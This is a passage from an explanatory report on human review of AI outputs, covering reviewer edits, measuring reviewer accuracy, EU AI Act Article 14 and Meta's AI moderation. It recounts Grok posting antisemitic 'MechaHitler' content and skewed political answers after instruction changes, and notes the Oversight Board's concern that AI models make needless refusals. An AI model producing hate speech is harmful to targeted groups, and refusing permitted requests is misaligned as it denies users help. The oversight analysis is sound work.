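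Training the assistant on corrected replies is riskier because the corrections may include facts the model had no access to. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined medical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained such facts, for example from an unrecorded conversation with the patient. Similarly, a reviewer might ring the depot and add "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday." A model trained on this edit may learn to invent delivery days.

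Jeong and colleagues simulated edits to hospital summaries and trained three small models on them. Training on every edit made the models' summaries more like clinicians' own, but less faithful to the patients' records. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers first removed edits that the records didn't support, the models kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy.

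Reviewers' personal habits were harder to filter out. Software that sorted edits into personal preferences and general improvements matched the experts' majority view on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. A habit can affect more replies once it enters the training data. Suppose ten reviewers share the company's 2,440 flagged replies a day, and one of them always deletes offers of a phone call as a waste of time. That habit affects at most about 244 replies a day. If the company trains the assistant on this reviewer's edits, the habit could affect all 100,000 daily replies, and customers who can't use the app would suffer most. The company can limit the damage by capping each reviewer's share of the training examples and having a colleague confirm a sample of them.

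*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) assumes that edits are reasonably good because users want to solve their own problems. A reviewer who corrects replies meant for other people has less at stake and may not share their preferences.

A change to the instructions spreads even faster, because it needs no training. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok without asking anyone to confirm the change. Grok then briefly refused to use sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Later that year, Musk complained publicly about one of Grok's answers and promised to fix it. In New York Times tests described by The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half the questions by 11 July. A company can reduce this risk by requiring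 a second person to approve each change to the instructions and by testing the new version on old conversations before releasing it.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok replies publicly on the social network X, so thousands of people can read a harmful reply before anyone corrects it. On 8 July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", praised Hitler and repeated stereotypes about Jews, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

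xAI traced the problem to a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which accidentally brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports, until xAI switched off Grok's replies on the afternoon of 8 July. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of how it tested the instructions to find the harmful ones. It blamed three. They told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human in an engaging way. By xAI's account, they led Grok to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

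News outlets pointed to a different instruction. NPR reported that xAI had told Grok over the preceding weekend not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and had removed that instruction on 8 July. Both explanations could be partly right, and outsiders can't tell how much each instruction contributed.

xAI deleted posts, removed the old code and promised to publish the new instructions. It also said that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", in a statement quoted by CBS News. By then people had read the posts, including a widely viewed one that accused a named account of celebrating children's deaths, on the basis of a screenshot of a woman who apparently had no connection to the account.

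The posts also affected Grok. The new Grok 4 model searched the web for information about its own identity and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison writes that xAI then added an instruction not to trust outside sources about the model's identity, and later strengthened that instruction.

xAI's public record of its instructions was no help in tracing the original fault. Willison could not find the blamed line about political correctness anywhere in the published history, which xAI updated by hand. He recommended that xAI publish each new version automatically when it goes into use.

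## Checking that the review works

An approval looks the same in the company's records whether the reviewer read the reply carefully or clicked without reading it. The EDPS reports that many staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme processed debt notices without a proper review. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of approvals doesn't measure. The company needs tests that reviewers can't pass without reading the replies.

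### Time and overrides

The easiest test is to measure how long a reviewer spends on each reply. At about 240 words a minute, a 120-word reply takes 30 seconds to read, so someone who approves it in four seconds has skimmed it at best. A long time doesn't prove that anyone read the reply, because it may stay on the screen while the reviewer does something else. Very short times help identify careless approvals, but setting a target for average time would mostly lead people to wait before clicking.

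Another common measure is the override rate, the share of a machine's judgements that people reject. At the invented company, a reviewer overrides the detector by releasing a flagged reply unchanged. In the earlier calculation, reviewers recognised 80% of the 450 flagged violations and wrongly changed or blocked 5% of the 1,990 false alarms, so they released about 1,980 of the 2,440 flagged replies, an override rate of 81%. Releasing 81% of the replies at random would give the same override rate but let through about 365 violations instead of 90. The company can see this difference only if it calculates the rate separately for violations and false alarms.

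| | Overrides when the detector is right | Overrides when the detector is wrong | All overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who read the replies | 20% | 95% | 81% |
| Someone clicking at random | 81% | 81% | 81% |

To split the rate, someone has to establish the right answer for at least a sample of the replies.

### Separating skill from caution

Two reviewers who are equally good at recognising violations can differ in how sure they need to be before they act. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, measures this threshold separately from skill. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

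The theory assumes that each reply gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. Violations give stronger impressions on average, but some acceptable replies look worse than some violations. The reviewer acts whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off, called the criterion. Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions from violations and from acceptable replies, measured in standard deviations.

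Both quantities come from the hit rate H, which is the reviewer's recall, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of acceptable replies that the reviewer wrongly treats as violations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer with a higher c needs a stronger impression before acting. The last two columns below show what would happen if each reviewer handled all of the company's flagged replies for a day.

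| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Violations missed | Acceptable replies changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 90 | 100 |
| Second reviewer | 60% | 1% | 2.6 | 1.0 | 180 | 20 |

The second reviewer is slightly better at distinguishing violations from acceptable replies, but she misses twice as many violations. More training in recognising stereotypes would not address the main problem. If she accepted the same 5% false-alarm rate as her colleague, the theory predicts that she would catch about 82% of violations. The company could therefore explain to her that a missed violation does more harm than a needless edit. A reviewer with a low d′ is more likely to need clearer rules, more context or more time.

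### Why people miss rare violations

People often become more cautious about reporting what they are looking for when it is rare. Most of the evidence concerns searching for objects in pictures, not reviewing text. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

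*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other objects (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, because the less precise studies tended to find larger shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

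Lapses of attention may also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

But reviewing replies may be more like sorting than searching, and sorting can produce the opposite error. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include milder cases. A reviewer who rarely sees a real stereotype might likewise start objecting to harmless remarks. When people got feedback on each answer, they became more cautious, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. The company therefore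 can't predict which way its reviewers will drift, so it has to measure both hits and false alarms.

The detector gives reviewers some protection by making violations less rare among the replies they read. Violations make up 18% of flagged replies but only 0.5% of all replies, the rate a person approving every reply would encounter. Even among flagged replies, though, the most serious violations, such as refusing a refund because of a customer's age, may turn up only once a week.

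### Hidden test items

Airports test baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), screeners who detect the threat learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

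The company could mix known violations into its review queue in the same way, with software to stop them from reaching customers. It would also need to include replies known to be acceptable, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by blocking everything. The test items must look like ordinary work. If they all lack an order number, for example, reviewers will soon recognise them and do better on the tests than on real replies.

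If each of the company's ten reviewers gets two known violations and three known acceptable replies a day, their reading increases by about 2%. A reviewer who recognises 48 of the 60 known violations over 30 working days has a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. That range is too wide to rank individual reviewers. The whole team reviews 600 known violations over the same period, which reduces the margin of error to about 3 percentage points either way.

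Hidden items may also help people find real targets. Becker and colleagues had 32 students search for two rare letters among similar shapes. When the researchers added test displays with feedback, the students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary displays, up from 68.0%, with no significant change in false alarms. But in a related experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the test displays. If the company's hidden items were all slurs, reviewers might get better at spotting slurs but not polite stereotypes.

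Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes an earlier study of seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Hidden items are therefore mainly useful for measuring how well reviewers perform, though they may also improve performance.

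When a reviewer scores poorly, the EDPS advises organisations to look for causes in the system first, such as too many alerts or procedures that give too little guidance. If every reviewer's hit rate falls in the same week, the company should check the workload before it retrains anyone.

### A second reviewer who can't see the first verdict

Hidden items cover only the kinds of violation somebody thought to include, whereas a second review can use real replies. The EDPS distinguishes two versions. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, both people judge the case without knowing each other's decision. Sequential review suits a serious case that needs reflection, but the second person may go along with the first. Parallel review avoids this influence, so it is the better test.

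It also allows a rough estimate of what both reviewers missed. Suppose two reviewers separately read the same batch of replies, and the policy's author then confirms which of their findings are real violations. The first reviewer found 40, the second found 35, and 28 of these were the same. The first reviewer therefore found 28 of the second's 35, or 80%. If that rate applies to the whole batch, the 40 violations that the first reviewer found are 80% of the total:

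estimated violations = 40 / (28 / 35) = 50

Together the two reviewers found 47, so about three escaped both of them. The real number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that one person's misses are unrelated to the other's. If neither reviewer recognises flattering stereotypes, the estimate won't include any of them.

### Random checks of released replies

None of these tests covers violations the detector missed. To find out what customers receive, someone has to read a random sample of released replies, including those sent without review.

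Suppose an expert reads 200 a day for 15 working days and finds four violations in 3,000 replies. That is a rate of 0.13%, or about 133 violations a day if the company releases roughly 100,000 replies. With only four violations, however, chance has a large effect, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.34%, or from 36 to 341 a day. The company knows that its reviewers correct 360 violations a day, so the share it catches overall could be:

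- at best: 360 / (360 + 36) ≈ 91%
- at worst: 360 / (360 + 341) ≈ 51%

The combined catch rate of 72% calculated earlier is well inside this range, but so are much better and much worse rates. A sample four times as large would roughly halve the uncertainty. With 16 violations in 12,000 replies, the range would narrow to between 62% and 83%.

A sample with no violations doesn't prove that the system produces none. If the true violation rate is p, the chance that 3,000 random replies are all acceptable is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so a clean sample of 3,000 is still compatible with about 100 violations in every 100,000 daily replies. The rule of three approximates this limit on p by dividing 3 by the sample size.

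The upper limit is much higher for a small group of customers. If 60 of the 3,000 replies mention a disability and none is a violation, the rate among such replies could still be as high as 5%. The EDPS recommends samples that are diverse enough to reveal differences between groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. A company that samples some replies more heavily must correct for that when estimating the overall rate. It still needs paired tests to detect unequal treatment.

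The expert can also miss violations or mark acceptable replies as violations. Wrongly marking 1% of acceptable replies would add about 30 false violations to the four real ones, so a second person should check every marked reply before the company calculates a violation rate.

### What Article 14 requires

The law is less specific about testing. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI in products regulated under the safety laws listed in Annex I and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. An assistant that answers questions about late parcels probably falls outside both groups, but a language model that ranks job applicants could well be covered.

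In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance
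- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

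None of these duties apply yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

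The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows an official standard, so companies have strong reason to want the standards first. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

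### Whether organisations should have to prove it

Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Its wording on automation bias is especially weak, because the Joint Research Centre's experiment with forewarned professionals suggests that the awareness it calls for may not be enough. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) conclude that the Act only partly puts its fairness aims into effect. Among other gaps, they note that it has no provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last.

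*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two main ways regulators could check compliance. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the system has a stop button and that somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. This is cheap, but an organisation could meet every item and still miss most errors. The second is to observe overseers at work and count the errors they catch. Such studies need specialist staff, their results may not apply in other settings, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat them. The researchers suggest combining the two, for instance by running a study when the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

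An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, goes further by calling for compulsory randomised trials of oversight before approval. Under its plan, a system would stay out of use if overseers couldn't prevent its biases. The piece describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

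The main objection to compulsory trials is their cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are already too demanding, and that the 2026 amendments only provided more time. Compulsory trials would add to that burden, probably most for small companies. A regulator that required proof of fair outcomes would also have to choose between conflicting measures of fairness.

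The EDPS's 2025 guidance, which is not a legal interpretation, falls between checklists and compulsory trials. It recommends regular outside audits that examine how much people rely on the system, whether they have enough time, and whether their employer lets them challenge the system. It also calls for standard measures of oversight performance and describes the researcher Johann Laux's proposal that organisations publish their test results.

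The work involved is a good reason not to run a full trial after every update, but a weaker reason to skip basic measurement. At the invented company, 50 hidden items and 200 randomly chosen replies a day would add about 10% to the reviewers' reading. If the law required companies to report the results, they would be tempted to raise their hit rates by choosing easy hidden items. An outside auditor should therefore choose the items, or at least check how difficult they are.

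## How much human review can cover

Hidden test items and random checks would add only about 10% to the reading at the hypothetical company, but reviewers also have to get through the flagged replies in a working day. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds to read a typical reply and another 30 to look through the conversation and decide can review 60 replies an hour.

### Hours and people

At that pace, reading all 100,000 daily replies would take about 1,667 hours a day, and reading only the 2,440 flagged replies would take about 41. The table compares this pace with the pace of other kinds of review. Its staffing figures are based on each person reviewing for six hours a day.

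| Pace | Where the pace comes from | All 100,000 replies | 2,440 flagged replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 an hour | Snapchat moderators, short posts | 500 hours, 83 people | 12 hours, 2 people |
| 60 an hour | Assumption for the company | 1,667 hours, 278 people | 41 hours, 7 people |
| 25 an hour | Fact-checking, all sentences | 4,000 hours, 667 people | 98 hours, 16 people |
| 14 an hour | Fact-checking, harder sentences | 7,143 hours, 1,190 people | 174 hours, 29 people |

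The Snapchat moderators in the experiment with policy rules and tags spent about 18 seconds on each post. Raters working for Jain and colleagues, who could search the web before deciding whether a sentence was accurate, averaged 25.2 ratings an hour on the full set of sentences and 14.2 on those where the AI was less confident. The people in Germany who had to choose which law a post broke were about as slow, typically taking three to four minutes per post with AI help.

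The company's reviewers would do both quick and slow work. An insult takes seconds to recognise, but deciding whether the assistant wrongly refused a refund means checking the order records. Suppose 5% of the flagged replies, or 122 a day, need the slower treatment:

- 122 replies at 14 an hour: 8.7 hours
- 2,318 replies at 60 an hour: 38.6 hours

The company's ten reviewers have 60 hours a day between them, so they could do these 47 hours of work and still have time for tests, complaints and training. If half the flagged replies needed slow treatment, the work would take about 107 hours, and the company would have to hire more people or flag fewer replies.

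Reading every reply would correct only a few more violations than reading flagged replies alone. Reviewers who recognised 80% of all 500 violations would correct 400 a day, compared with 360 when they read only flagged replies. Each of the 40 extra corrections would take about 41 hours of reading. If reviewers also wrongly changed or blocked 5% of the acceptable replies they read, they would make 4,975 such errors a day instead of about 100. The 80% figure is optimistic, because people often miss more violations when violations are rare. If reviewers recognised less than 72% of violations, they would correct fewer by reading everything than by reading only the flagged replies.

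Experienced reviewers won't necessarily work faster. In the last round of the fact-checking study, practised raters without AI help got 82.7% of sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round, but the average pace in the last round was only 13 ratings an hour. That average includes raters who had AI help, which slowed people down, so it is unclear whether taking longer made the practised raters more accurate.

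### Volumes at large providers

By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.6 billion a day. Reading one reply to each message, at 60 replies an hour, would take about 43 million hours a day, which is work for 7 million people. The volume is probably higher now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then, and in July 2026 OpenAI announced more than a billion active users across all its products, according to CTV News. OpenAI has found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

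Google reported in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* that its models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect their own software to them. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and in English each is about three-quarters of a word. Reading all of this text at 240 words a minute would take nearly 69 million people working around the clock, although much of it may be input from customers rather than model output.

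A detector would make the job manageable only if it raised very few false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable replies, as the invented company's does, it would raise about 51 million false alarms a day on ChatGPT's 2025 traffic, enough to occupy 143,000 reviewers. OpenAI later forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, which would imply about 220,000 a day on the same traffic, few enough for about 600 people to read. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.99% for false alarms to be nearly as rare as these violations.

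### Fatigue, distress and pay

Reviewers can't keep up the same standard all day. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like display for occasional double jumps of its hand. The viewers missed more jumps after the first half hour. The fact-checking raters worked for at most three hours in each round, so their results may overstate how well people review over a full shift.

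Toxic material can also harm the people who read or watch it. In 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports in which a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. These moderators were involved in a lawsuit, so the figure doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general. They had reviewed users' posts, including graphic images and videos, which are usually much more disturbing than a customer-service draft. Reviewers who test a general chatbot with hostile prompts could see far worse text than the company's reviewers do.

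A better detector can make this exposure more intense. When the company moves from the middle threshold to the high one, the share of flagged replies that are violations rises from 18% to 47%. Reviewers then see fewer violations in total, but with fewer harmless replies between them. The company could have reviewers alternate between flagged replies and random samples, which are nearly all harmless.

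Pay is often low. Meta has outsourced moderation to Kenya to cut costs, and Dupré notes that its longtime contractor there, Sama, has a reputation as a "sweatshop". *Time* magazine reported in 2022 that some of Sama's moderators took home as little as $1.50 an hour. Thomas and colleagues use a data-labelling service's price of $0.08 per item. At 60 items an hour, that is $4.80, less than the minimum wage in Britain or the United States, so a company employing reviewers in either country should expect to pay much more.

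### Languages and local knowledge

Reviewers for some languages are hard to find, whatever the pay. If the company sends 300 replies a day in Burmese and flags them at the usual rate, about seven will need review, which takes seven minutes. But the company still needs a Burmese speaker available throughout the day and another to cover absences or give a second opinion. Machine translation would let other reviewers help, but it may lose the rude or condescending tone they are looking for. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT use is growing fastest in Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese, so the problem is likely to grow.

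Meta presents language coverage as a major advantage of its new moderation systems, which it says work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. However, a system can judge content in a language without judging it accurately, as Meta's employees complain, and the company's published averages don't include results for individual languages.

Reviewers who speak the language can still miss coded hate speech. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that combats online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a caption that combines "6 million" with a juice-box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Without the video, a fluent English speaker who didn't know the code could easily miss the caption's meaning, and so could a model.

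### How volunteers handle machine-written text

Volunteers on Reddit and Wikipedia can remove AI-generated text that other people post, but they can't correct the model that wrote it. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, cites estimates that AI writes about 5% of the content on both sites, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn. Gilbert partly credits the volunteers for the difference, although the sites differ in many other ways.

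Gilbert helps to moderate AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history. Its moderators remove every answer that isn't thorough, including jokes, bare links and one-line replies. Reddit gives early answers more prominence, so without this rule a chatbot's instant reply could crowd out one that a historian spends hours writing. Because the rule is about quality, moderators can also remove poor machine-written answers without having to prove that a machine wrote them.

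Wikipedia relies partly on obvious signs to identify unreviewed machine text. In August 2025, editors of the English edition adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete pages with such signs, which include a chatbot's remarks to its user and references to works that don't exist. People who use a chatbot more carefully don't leave these signs.

Checking for AI-written posts takes time that moderators used to spend judging expertise. Moderators also make mistakes, and Gilbert says the AskHistorians team has banned real people it took for bots. Users also accuse each other of using AI, and once accused a famous historian. False accusations often fall on people learning English and people with disabilities, and some of the accused leave the community. The moderators delete public accusations, allow some uses of AI and hear appeals.

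False accusations are hard to avoid when few posts are machine-written. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are machine-written, and a moderator recognises 80% of them but also suspects 5% of the human-written ones. The moderator would suspect 40 machine-written posts and about 48 human-written ones, so more than half of the suspected posts would be written by people.

### Whether people should still judge single outputs

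Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a plan to use people mainly to write policies, train and evaluate the AI systems, and make the hardest decisions. The company says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and switches to it only when it consistently does better than existing methods. Meta planned for AI to take over more than 90% of human review requests for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

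The case for this change has grown stronger as models have improved. Thomas and colleagues cite an early test in which GPT-4 did almost as well as reviewers with limited training but worse than experts. Later, the AI fact-checker was more accurate than even the practised raters. Meta reports that one new system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Jain and colleagues also cite a 2024 review that found people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

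Keeping people in charge of every flagged reply could therefore leave more violations uncorrected. If a second model outperformed people by as much as Meta reports its own systems do, it would correct 10% more violations, or 396 a day instead of 360. Mistakes would fall by 13%, from about 190 to 165, counting both missed violations and acceptable replies changed or blocked. But Meta's tests used social media posts, so the company would have to test the second model on the kind of replies it would review before relying on it.

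The main objection is that people affected by a decision may have nobody who can explain or change it. Dupré quotes a Meta employee who said that even users who knew a member of staff found it very difficult to reach someone who could help. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's report that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds.

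*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 monthly rate. The increase is worth investigating, but the figures don't show that AI caused it, since the group may have received more reports or followed more political disputes.

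Meta says users can still appeal. Under its plan, people will still review appeals over disabled accounts, but Meta doesn't promise that a person will read an appeal about a single post. Appeals would protect even fewer people at the hypothetical company, because customers would rarely notice a subtle bias.

Requiring a person to approve every output doesn't guarantee accountability, as the Robodebt scheme showed. An affected customer needs someone with the time, information and authority to reconsider her case. A company can provide such a reviewer for complaints and serious decisions without having a person approve every delivery update.

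There are also practical reasons to have people keep judging some individual outputs. Jain and colleagues expect people to remain useful where their weaknesses differ from the AI's. They also argue that human values change, and that a model can't reliably tell what people want in entirely new situations without asking them. The Decoder reports that Meta trained its moderation models on reviewers' past decisions. If people stopped judging ordinary posts, newer models would have to learn from old decisions, other models, or appeals, which come only from people who object.

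The Oversight Board is an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (March 2026), Aswad, Carozza and the Board's other two co-chairs welcomed the prospect that AI moderation would reduce wrongful removals and reviewers' exposure to harmful material. But they warned that AI systems struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and called for regular audits and published test results. They want independent oversight whether people or AI systems make the decisions.

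The Board has since widened its work beyond Meta. In July 2026 it warned that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). If so, reviewers should look for needless refusals as well as harmful text. In October, the Board invited public comments on when LLM moderation systems should pass cases to people, how appeals should work and how to audit the systems (Oversight Board, 2026, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*). The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to publish guidance for the whole industry.

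Heer points out that Meta's difficulties also result from its decisions to build such vast platforms with so many features. A company that uses a language model can likewise choose how much the model does. If it can't find enough people to review refund refusals, it can let the assistant answer delivery questions and leave refund decisions to its staff.
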